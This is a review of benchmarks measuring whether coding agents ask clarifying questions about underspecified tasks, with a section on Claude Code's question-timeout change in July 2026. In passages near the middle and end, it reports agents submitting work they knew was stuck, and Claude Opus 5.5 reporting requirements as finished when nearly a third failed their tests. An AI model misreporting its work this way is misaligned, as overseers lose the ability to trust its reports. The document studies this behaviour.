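The results also don't reliably show progress over time, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder had up to 100 steps per task and a newer version of the harness, while the older models had 30 steps. The paper also gives inconsistent success rates for the two newer models. In the text, both are below 50% when they could ask questions, but the figures broken down by file names imply more than 50% for Qwen 3 Coder and more than 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.

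A model can also succeed without asking because it remembers the project. Given a shortened issue about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recited internet standards from memory, decided the existing cutoff year was wrong and chose the right rule. This could reflect either good professional judgement or contamination.

Agents probably benefit more from some answers than from others. *RealSWE* (2026), which gave agents realistic requests and no opportunity to ask questions, recommends that users state the desired behaviour when they report a bug and the motivation when they request a feature. An agent could sensibly ask for these details first when a request omits them.

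### Exercises with an obvious gap

The ClarEval benchmark by Li and colleagues, published in March 2026, returns to small exercises. GPT-4o made three unclear versions of each of 750 problems:

- **Missing goal:** "return the sum of all even numbers" became "write a function to process them".
- **Missing condition:** a request for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string became a request for a palindrome "using the given string".
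- **Vague term:** "sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "organize the list of items based on the 'id'".

All eleven agents had instructions to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. The experiment therefore shows how well they ask when told to, not whether they would ask in ordinary use. For each type of gap, the table gives the percentage of key questions each agent asked, first in a test that ended after one reply and then over a whole conversation.

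| Agent | One reply, all types | Conversation, missing goal | Conversation, missing condition | Conversation, vague term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 86.7 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 85.5 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.2 | 61.8 | 64.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 84.7 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 83.5 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 83.3 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 39.2 |
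| CodeLlama 70B | 81.7 | 43.4 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 81.6 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| o3 | 79.4 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 79.2 | 65.1 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| O4 (probably o4-mini) | 77.4 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| Average | 82.6 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 57.3 |

In these conversations, the averages for the three types are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, although Li and colleagues conclude that vague terms are the hardest type. The agents also recovered missing technical details at similar rates for all three types (71%, 70% and 71%). Vague terms did take slightly longer to clarify, averaging 1.78 turns compared with 1.69 for missing goals.

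The best evidence for the conclusion comes from a separate test in which GPT-4o wrote code without asking questions. It solved 6.7% of the exercises with vague terms, 9.8% of those with missing goals and 10.4% of those with missing conditions. These percentages match 11, 16 and 17 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the score for vague terms is only five or six exercises below the other two. With the gaps filled in, GPT-4o solved 89%. A large fall is to be expected, because the request may say no more than "process them".

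All eleven agents covered fewer key questions in a whole conversation than in one reply. This is puzzling because a conversation includes the first reply, so coverage should stay the same or rise as it continues. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to weak dialogue skills, but it seems more likely that the two tests counted questions differently. That would also affect the paper's correlation of 0.32, which is between scores on the two tests, not between coding and clarifying. The paper reports code success rates only for GPT-4o, which was not one of the eleven agents, so it can't show whether agents that code better also ask better questions.

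Some of the failures are also debatable. When told to "organize" a list by ID, GPT5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which direction, while CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order. The paper counts CodeLlama's response as a failure, but the original request didn't give a direction either, and ascending order is the usual default.

### Exercises with a small deletion

The gaps in ClarifyCodeBench, which Fang and colleagues published in July 2026, are much easier to overlook. One exercise asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Each of the 419 exercises has one to three deleted details, 1.65 on average. The models could not inspect a project or run code. On each turn, they had to ask exactly one question if they found an ambiguity and otherwise return code.

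The table shows results for six models. "Thinking" means the model could reason at length before it replied. The key-question score is the Turn-discounted Key Question Rate, which gives more credit for asking key questions early and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Questions per exercise | Key-question score | Solved with deletions and questions allowed | Solved with the complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
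| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 0.24 | 0.12 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than there were gaps, and many of its questions were irrelevant. GPT-5 solved one and a half times as many exercises as GPT-4o when the request was complete, but their key-question scores were almost the same. Being better at programming evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at noticing what a request leaves out.

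Turning on thinking didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 with unclear tasks either. It solved slightly more of the complete exercises but fewer of those with deletions, and asked slightly fewer questions. Fang and colleagues suggest that a thinking model works harder on the interpretation it has already chosen instead of asking for the missing detail. That is plausible, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model they tested both with and without thinking.

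They also found that performance fell sharply as the number of gaps grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the right question 27% of the time when an exercise had one gap, but asked both right questions only 8% of the time when it had two. That is close to the 7% (0.27 × 0.27) expected if the model has a 27% chance of finding each gap, independently of the other, so the result doesn't show that a second gap makes the first harder to notice. It does mean that a model with a modest success rate on single gaps will almost never clear up a request with several.

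The models were better at asking about precision and units than about comparison rules or the order of events. Of the five models tested without thinking, three asked every key question about numerical precision, but none asked more than 12.5% of those about comparison rules. Some of these categories seem to contain only a few questions, so the exact percentages mean little.

Some deletions created no real gap. In one exercise, a program has to handle up to 100 instructions that add or remove cards from a stack. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack would never be empty when a card had to be removed, but the request still said that the stack starts with 100 cards, which guarantees the same thing. The model misread the request and started with an empty stack, so its program failed. In another exercise, the annotators deleted an example showing the shortest palindrome for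 "ABC", but the word "shortest" remained in the instructions. Both cases appear in the paper as failures to ask, although a careful programmer would not have needed to. If many of the deletions are like this, the low key-question scores exaggerate how much the models overlooked.

### Where the three tests agree and differ

All three studies found that missing details lower success rates, and that most models leave those details unresolved even when the instructions invite questions. *Ambig-SWE* and Fang and colleagues also found that some of the models that asked the fewest questions were strong at coding. One of them, Qwen 3 Coder, resolves fully specified SWE-bench issues about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

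The scores can't be compared across studies. Two of the studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Li and colleagues' one-reply test, it covered 85% of the key questions. On ClarifyCodeBench, with thinking turned off, it asked an average of 0.29 questions per exercise, and the exercises had an average of 1.65 gaps, so it asked about at most 18% of them. Taken alone, each result would lead to the opposite conclusion about how well the model notices unclear requests.

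| | *Ambig-SWE* | Li and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | An issue in an existing project | A small exercise | A small exercise |
| How details were removed | GPT-4o wrote an abstract summary | GPT-4o removed a goal or condition, or made a term vague | Two people deleted one to three details |
| Can the model investigate? | Yes | No | No |
| Questions per message | Any number | Any number | One |
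| Needless questions on complete tasks | Counted | Not counted | Not counted in the original study |

Instructions are unlikely to explain the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because both benchmarks told it to ask if the request was unclear. The rule of one question per message may explain some of it, but the amount of missing information probably matters more. Nobody can write a useful function from "process them", so the gap is obvious, whereas an exercise with one sentence missing may still look complete. The model can then write a reasonable program without considering another interpretation. In a private benchmark, removing a task's purpose therefore tests something quite different from removing one business rule, even if both tasks count as underspecified.

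Li and colleagues also had no control tasks, so their coverage scores may make agents that ask about everything look better than they are. Llama 3.1 came close to asking about everything in *Ambig-SWE* under the strongest instruction.

### Results for newer models

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the ClarifyCodeBench test with newer models and added 80 complete exercises as controls. Each model could ask up to five questions and used low reasoning effort. The table gives the results for the ordinary prompt.

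| Model | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that were useful | Key-question score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 45% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16% | 42% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 59% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 21% | 0.15 |

These scores are in roughly the same range as the older models' scores. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5, which scored 0.21, but this is only a rough comparison because the question limit and reasoning effort were different. GPT-5.5 asks few questions, but most of them are good.

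Not asking about most of the gaps hurt GPT-5.5's results less than its low coverage suggests. When it used a method that generates and filters possible questions, it asked about 37% of the gaps instead of 15%, but the share of unclear exercises it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Many of the extra answers evidently didn't affect whether the code passed, either because the model would have guessed correctly or because the gap didn't matter. This is consistent with the two questionable deletions described above.

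The harness affected needless questions more than useful ones. Fang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, in both Claude Code and OpenHands. Its questions covered 6% of the gaps in Claude Code and 8% in OpenHands. But it also asked at least one question on 4 of the 80 complete exercises (5%) in Claude Code and on 26 (32.5%) in OpenHands. Switching to OpenHands mainly made the model more likely to interrupt for no reason, which an engineer might mistake for the model becoming much more inquisitive.

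No one seems to have published results from any of these short tests for the leading models of autumn 2026. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on whole projects and told them to clarify the requirements first, so its results don't show whether these models would notice a small gap unprompted.

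## Do models ask the right questions during long projects?

A long project gives an agent more chances to find gaps in the specification than a short exercise. But many gaps appear only after the agent has read the code or tried something, and by then it may have built a lot on a wrong assumption. In an example from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, an agent spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The agent would have avoided this wasted work if it had asked at its second action.

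The answers may also be scattered. In a short exercise, the agent can only ask the user, but in a company, one requirement may be in an old document, another in a chat log, and a third known only to a colleague on another team. These sources may disagree. The agent has to work out whom to ask as well as what to ask, and remember the answers until the work is finished.

### How much the answers help

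LHAW, which Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, has 285 tasks with details removed: 100 code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks in which the agent has to use outside services, and 85 office jobs in a simulated software company. In the repeated trials described earlier, the missing details decided the outcome of 121 tasks, made it vary in 94, and were harmless in 70.

The table gives the results for the code repairs. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

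| Model | Runs with at least one question | Solved with the full request | Solved with the reduced request | Solved with the reduced request and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 93% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 87% | 73% | 72% |

Only GPT-5.2 recovered everything it had lost. Its 91% is slightly above its score with full requests because the 100 reduced tasks come from 75 originals, some of which count more than once. In the other two groups, asking questions recovered only part of the loss. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the outside-service tasks with full requests, 47% with reduced requests and 78% when it could ask questions. On the office jobs, which the models often failed even with full requests, asking questions raised scores by 4 to 7 percentage points.

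Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models ask too little. Asking questions clearly helped in the code repairs, but GPT-5.2 was not selective. It asked in 81% of its runs, although the missing detail was harmless in 35 of the 100 repairs. Even if it asked in every run of the other 65, at least 16% of all its runs contained questions it had no need to ask. An LLM judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 12% for Gemini 3 Pro.

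Among runs with at least one question, the same judge found that Gemini 3 Flash asked too few questions in 31% and GPT-5.2 in 21%. These figures may understate the difference because they exclude the many runs in which a Gemini model asked nothing.

How often a model asks questions also depends on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs on the outside-service tasks but only 11% of its runs on code repairs. A model that asks sensible questions about a spreadsheet may not do the same in a codebase.

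When agents could ask questions, removing more information did not always hurt their results. When they could not ask, the five models solved an average of 51% of the outside-service tasks with one detail missing and 39% with two. When they could, they averaged 71% and 73%. Two missing details may make it more obvious that something is wrong, much as "process them" did in the short exercises.

### Gaps that appear during the work

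HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, tests whether an agent asks for help only when it can't resolve something by itself. Half of the 300 tasks are software changes from SWE-Bench Pro and half are database queries. Each task has three to five gaps. One database task mentions "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". In one software task, a requirement gives administrators a special privilege and another source denies it.

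The agent can discover most of these gaps only by exploring the code or database, and it must fill all of them to pass. The table shows the April 2026 results, where a task again counts as solved if one of three runs succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with all the answers | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
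| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

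(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best model, 38% on database tasks and 12% on software.)

The large drop in tasks solved makes the agents' questions look worse than they were. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it asks about all four in 14% of runs (0.61⁴) and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. That is close to the 39% of database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved. It asked about most of the gaps and failed because it usually missed one or two. The share of gaps an agent asked about is therefore a better guide to its judgement than the share of tasks it solved.

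No model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about general engineering practice that they fill these gaps with common patterns, even when the project needs something else. The meaning of a business term in a database is harder to guess, so the gap is easier to recognise.

An LLM judge also classified more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models typically acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. On the database tasks, wrong beliefs accounted for 76–88% of their reasoning failures. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem but did not ask about it. In 45% of its failures that the judge classed under "alignment", the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

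### When the answer comes too late

If gaps appear during the work, an agent will have to ask some questions late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how much harm the delay does. The researchers took 84 of LHAW's tasks, prevented the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing detail themselves partway through. For example, a message might begin "By the way, I should have mentioned" and then give the required file format. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with the full request.

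The results are clearest for the tasks with outside services. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four models, when the missing detail was the goal (what to produce) or an input (which data or file to use).

| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80 | 57 |
| After 10% of the work | 78 | 46 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 |
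| After 50% | 44 | 36 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

Learning the goal at the 10% point was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by the 30% point most of the benefit was gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point fell on the first or second action, and the agent in effect needed to know the goal before it did anything. Information about missing inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can sometimes find the right file by exploring.

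The paper's abstract overstates the harm of late answers when it says that an answer in the second half of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. A late answer about a missing goal made almost no difference, and in the code repairs, a late answer about a constraint, such as a rule or threshold, still helped. Agents solved 81% of those tasks when they learned the constraint 10% of the way through, 68% when they learned it 90% of the way through, and 56% when they never did. A coding agent can go back and change what it has written, so a late answer is often still usable. But only 18 of the 84 tasks were code repairs, too few for a precise estimate.

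The researchers also ran three models on the office jobs, for 100 sessions each, and let them decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far too late to clarify the goal, going by the table above, but the comparison is loose because the office jobs are longer than the tasks in the table.

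Asking everything at the start would not solve the problem, because some gaps are hard to find without exploring the project. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found few of the gaps until it could look at the database. An agent can ask what the result is for before exploring the project, then read the project without editing it and ask about rules and exceptions as they come up. Those questions come later, but there is little to undo when the user answers because the agent has only been reading.

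### Settling the specification before coding

Another way to avoid late answers is to make writing the specification a separate task. In *Turning Intent into Specifications*, Wang, Han and colleagues present SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests only this stage and requires no code. It has 50 software projects and 48 simulated users who differ in experience, priorities and patience. For example, one user who wants a data storage platform might prefer local encrypted files, while another might want everything in the cloud.

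For each project, the simulated user answers 80 multiple-choice design questions, such as how to recover deleted files. The agent sees a short request and a record of the user's earlier conversations about other software. It can ask the user a limited number of questions, one per round, and then has to predict the user's answers to all 80. Questions on which the user has no preference don't count. In a second test, the agent writes a full specification, which a panel of LLM judges scores for coverage, precision, consistency, insight and readability.

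The agents asked either too few questions or too many. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, was told to keep interviewing the user unless it was confident about every design decision, but it started work while it still had questions to ask and got many of the user's preferences wrong. Claude Code and Cursor's command-line agent tended to ask about every open choice until they had no questions left. The later questions added little, and longer conversations sometimes led to worse specifications.

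Some questions don't help because the user can't answer them. When an agent asks about automated deployment, a beginner may reply, "I don't think I use any of those things." The agent has used a round and still has to make the decision.

The researchers' own agent, Buddy, changes how the questions are chosen. It works in five steps:

1. It drafts a specification and lists its assumptions and the questions it can't answer.
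2. It divides the design into separate choices with four options each. For a personal website, the options for privacy might be a fully public site, a public site with hidden contact details, a password or invitations only.
3. It uses the earlier conversations to write a profile of the user, and creates three simulated users from it.
4. The simulated users pick an option for each choice. If they agree with high confidence, Buddy adopts their option without asking the real user.
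5. For the remaining choices, Buddy writes several possible questions and asks the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. It then updates the specification and checks it for contradictions.

The second step makes Buddy write down alternative readings before it can decide that a question is unnecessary. This addresses a weakness of the cost rule described earlier, under which an agent that has thought of only one reading has no reason to ask. The fourth step is riskier because all three simulated users come from the same record, so their agreement may only reflect a shared mistake. Wang, Han and colleagues point out that someone who wanted a minimal portfolio site may want a dashboard full of features at work.

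Buddy also creates choices only for things the user's proposal mentions. This keeps the interview short, but it will tend to miss issues the user hasn't thought of. If the owner in the invoice example never mentioned part payments, Buddy would not create a choice about them.

### From answers to working software

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether an agent can arrive at a good specification and whether it then builds what the specification says. It has 480 projects, 40 in each of twelve programming languages. In each project, the agent has to reproduce the behaviour of a real open-source program from scratch, without seeing the original. Hidden tests check only what the finished program does, so its internal design can differ from the original's.

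The benchmark describes every project at four levels of detail. The vaguest version is a short request that omits examples and many requirements about interfaces, unusual inputs and structure. The second version restores some of these, the third lacks only a few details, and the fourth is the full specification. On average, the vaguest version has 276 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the full one has 6,764. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and each reply can settle up to three points.

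The table gives the July 2026 results for the vaguest version in Claude Code.

| Model | Hidden tests passed | Missing requirements obtained | Questions used, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 69.6% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 73.7% | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 56.3% | 11.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 63.9% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 57.7% | 12.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.8% | 44.3% | 11.3 |

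These agents asked many questions, and the better ones obtained about 70% of the missing information. They still failed most of the tests, and no model produced more than 13 projects out of 480 that passed every test.

Peng and colleagues compared the four levels on the 50 smallest projects. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and the two Claude models did best with the full specification, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 did not. Among the three incomplete versions, more detail did not always raise the score. The researchers then added every stored answer to the vaguest request, so the agent had nothing left to ask. The four models that had done best with the full specification did worse with this version, which contained all the requirements but listed them as separate answers instead of organising them into a document.

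Another experiment suggests that the agents lacked an easy way to check their work. The missing information included example inputs with their correct outputs, which an agent could obtain by asking. When Peng and colleagues also put these examples in the project folder as ready-to-run files, GLM-5.1 could run them and see its mistakes, and its pass rate on the 50 projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. Better questions can't explain the improvement, because the model obtained slightly fewer of the missing requirements than before (61.2% against 63.8%).

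The harness also affected test results. GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% of the tests on these projects in Claude Code and 31.5% in OpenHands, although it obtained slightly more requirements in OpenHands. Someone who compared only the finished programs might wrongly conclude that it asked worse questions in OpenHands.

### Requirements held by colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, November 2026) tests agents in a setting closer to work in a large company. The test has 101 assignments in 101 real codebases, covering eleven programming languages. Each agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and know different things. The agent starts with a brief handover note and has to collect requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict.

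A German article by Cornelißen (2026), *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, gives more detail. The handover note averages just over 200 words, and the missing requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent also has a project board, documents in several versions, chat logs and old code changes to search, and eight hours to finish. The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

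| Model | Tests passed for the requested change | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages to its colleagues in a typical run and obtained roughly 2% of the requirements they held.

To find out how much of the shortfall came from missing information, the study gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but neither completed more assignments. GPT-6 Astra had failed 37% of the tests and Seed Evolving 61%, so missing information explains at most about two-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's failures and about a quarter of Seed Evolving's.

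Even these shares probably overstate the harm from poor questions, because a complete specification also saves the agent the hours it would have spent asking. It also puts the requirements in one place, which helped most models in ICAE-Bench.

A detailed analysis of Claude Opus 5.5's runs supports this. Its first question on a topic went to the right colleague 93% of the time on average, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it never returned to the question in 153 of the 450 cases (34%) where a colleague asked it to wait.

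Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% involved a requirement that Claude Opus 5.5 already knew about. The model also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. An engineer reading its handover note could not have told which ones.

GPT-5.6 Terra played all the colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra classified the agent's behaviour, so the explanations are less certain than the test results. *CoworkerBench* (2026), another benchmark with simulated colleagues, notes that SWE-CoWork's colleagues answer questions that supply enough context. Real colleagues may be vaguer, slower or wrong, but they may volunteer something the agent didn't know to ask about.

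The newest models may do better. In *ORGWorld*, Wong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly completed 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays, each with 15 colleagues and a project that depended on their help. Thirteen of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. The work was general office duties rather than large code changes, and the benchmark doesn't score questions separately. Still, the result shows that at least one model can keep track of many obligations for a whole simulated day.

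### Better questions or more questions

Peng and colleagues tested directly whether more questions help, by changing GLM-5.1's limit on the 50 smallest projects.

| Maximum number of questions | Missing requirements obtained | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 | 71.4% | 34.4% |

Going from 8 questions to 16 helped a lot. With 24, the agent learned more, but its software scored 3 points lower and a larger share of its questions matched nothing on the list of missing requirements. The sample is small, so the lower score may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the last eight questions were worth the user's time.

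LHAW shows a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks with outside services. Under the ordinary instructions, the model asked 186 questions and its partial progress improved by 23.3 points, the gain mentioned earlier. When Pu and colleagues told it that the user was there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124 and gained 16.7. Asking 80 more questions therefore added 2.3 points to the gain, while asking 62 fewer reduced it by 6.6. The model evidently kept some of its best questions when it asked fewer, but it also dropped some that mattered.

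These results don't show that agents should generally ask less. GPT-5.2 asked more often than any other model in LHAW's code repairs and was the only one to gain much from it. In HiL-Bench's software tasks, every model left more than 60% of the gaps unmentioned. For many models, the first improvement would be to start asking questions.

Once an agent asks questions, its choice of questions matters more than their number. Asking about the goal at the first action can determine almost all of the agent's success on the task, but asking near the end may not help at all. Questions about harmless details never help much. An agent that asks the right person the right question still gains nothing if it forgets to collect the answer or never checks that the code does what the answer requires.

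An engineer can test which questions an agent chooses by limiting it to one or two on a task with five or six gaps. Without a limit, two agents may both ask about everything important, even if one of them asks 20 questions to do it. If each could ask the owner of the invoice export only two questions, the first agent would ask about payment dates and dollars, while the second might use one of its questions to ask about the file name.

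## Can instructions, tools or training make models ask better questions?

An engineer whose agent asks poor questions can change its instructions, give it a different tool for asking, or use a model trained to write questions. But any of these changes may only make the agent ask more questions. She still has to check its coverage, useful share and needless-question rate to find out whether it also chooses them better.

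### The model, the harness and the instructions

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on 48 practical tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder. Each task had a complete version and six unclear ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. Across 20,160 runs, the rate at which agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. The same change of harness could also raise one model's success rate and lower another's, so a score applies only to the model and harness tested together.

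No combination solved the problem of missing constraints. When a constraint was unclear, the share of tasks the agents finished fell by only 2 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected all the constraints fell by 73 points. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run that asked a question with the same combination's average on the complete version of the task. Even with this generous estimate, most of the constraint violations remained, which suggests that the agents seldom asked about the missing constraints.

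Instructions can change along with the model, even inside one harness. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview published in July 2026, Cat Wu said that Claude Code now has a different system prompt (the standing instructions from the harness) for each model. The newest models get one that is 80% shorter, while older models keep the full version. An engineer who compares an old Claude model with a new one in Claude Code is therefore also comparing two sets of instructions.

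*Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in the same simple harness rather than in commercial ones, because nobody can reproduce a score from a product that has since been updated. That makes sense for a published comparison of models, but an engineer choosing a product for work has to test the product itself and accept that her results will go out of date.

### Asking for an interview

One popular instruction is for the agent to interview the engineer. She describes her idea roughly, then tells the agent to ask about anything that would change the result and to write a specification before any code. A milder form is a standing instruction to ask first whenever a request is unclear. Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, applies the research on clarifying questions to Codex in this way, using its planning mode and the instructions it reads from an AGENTS.md file.

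The evidence for these habits is mostly users' impressions. In a Hacker News discussion with Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, one commenter reported that Claude Fable works more carefully when told "keep me in the loop". This may well be true, but a user who only sees the run with the instruction can't tell whether the agent would have built the right thing without it.

Instructing models to ask questions has had mixed results. In *Ambig-SWE*, the strongest instruction to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 more selective about when to ask than the neutral instruction did, but made Claude Sonnet 3.5 interrupt far more often on issues that were already complete. Experimental instructions can also be unlike anything a requester would write. Pu and colleagues warned their agents that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, which gives an agent an extra reason to ask about details.

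A more precise instruction tells the model to estimate its uncertainty before deciding whether to ask. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells an agent doing simulated household tasks to rate each request from 0 to 1. A request scores 0 if it specifies everything, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. The prompt also tells it to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. For the invoice export, that would be true of the file name but not of the choice between issue date and payment date. Like the fixed thresholds discussed earlier, this one doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

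### Claude Code's question tool

Claude Code has a tool, AskUserQuestion, for asking the user multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, one call can contain up to four questions, each with two to four options. The user may be able to pick several options or type a different answer, and the program can show a preview of each option, such as a page layout. Claude uses the tool most in plan mode, where it explores the code and asks questions before proposing changes.

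Offering options with a question makes it quicker to answer and shows which readings the model has considered, but it can also mislead the user. If the model offers "issue date" and "due date" for the invoice export, a hurried owner may choose one of them when she wants the payment date. A simulated user must therefore be able to reject all the options.

The limits of the AskUserQuestion tool can also affect a benchmark. Subagents (helpers the main agent delegates work to) can't use it, so a subagent that finds a gap in the specification has to guess or report back. If the benchmark's author restricts the agent to a list of tools that omits AskUserQuestion, the agent loses its normal way of asking, and the author could easily mistake the lack of questions for a reluctance to ask.

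### The July 2026 change

Until the summer of 2026, a question from AskUserQuestion stayed on the screen until the user answered it. Anthropic then changed Claude Code to continue by itself if nobody answered within 60 seconds. In the Hacker News discussion, Thariq Shihipar said he made the change after many users told him that questions were blocking long jobs. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good. One commenter agreed that the problem was real. They had left Claude working on an hours-long project and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask something.

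Other users were angry. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes how Claude went ahead three times in one day while the user was still thinking about a question. Anthropic's release notes for *v2.1.198*, dated 1 July, list several changes in behaviour but not this one. Shihipar apologised and agreed that the change should have been optional and in the changelog. He hadn't designed the tool as a safety check, but some users had come to rely on it as one.

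Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 3 July. Questions now wait indefinitely unless the user chooses a limit of 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes. Timonweb's complaint came six days later, but its author had probably not yet updated.

Accounts differ on who made the choice when time ran out. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, says the optional version accepts whichever answer is highlighted at that moment. Timonweb says Claude picks the answer. The difference matters for a benchmark because in the first case the model may treat the answer as the user's decision, while in the second it treats the answer as its own guess.

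Suppose the invoice task's author answers questions by hand. In June, the agent asks whether to convert dollars to euros, she takes 90 seconds to check the rule, and the export passes. While the change is in effect, the same model asks the same question, but Claude Code stops waiting after 60 seconds and continues without converting the amounts, so the export fails. Coverage and the useful share are the same in both runs. If she recorded only the resolve rate, she would conclude that the model had got worse.

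Other changes in the same week could have affected her results. Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026) announces that Claude Sonnet 5 became the default model on several plans, and that some background agents began publishing finished work as a draft code change instead of stopping to ask.

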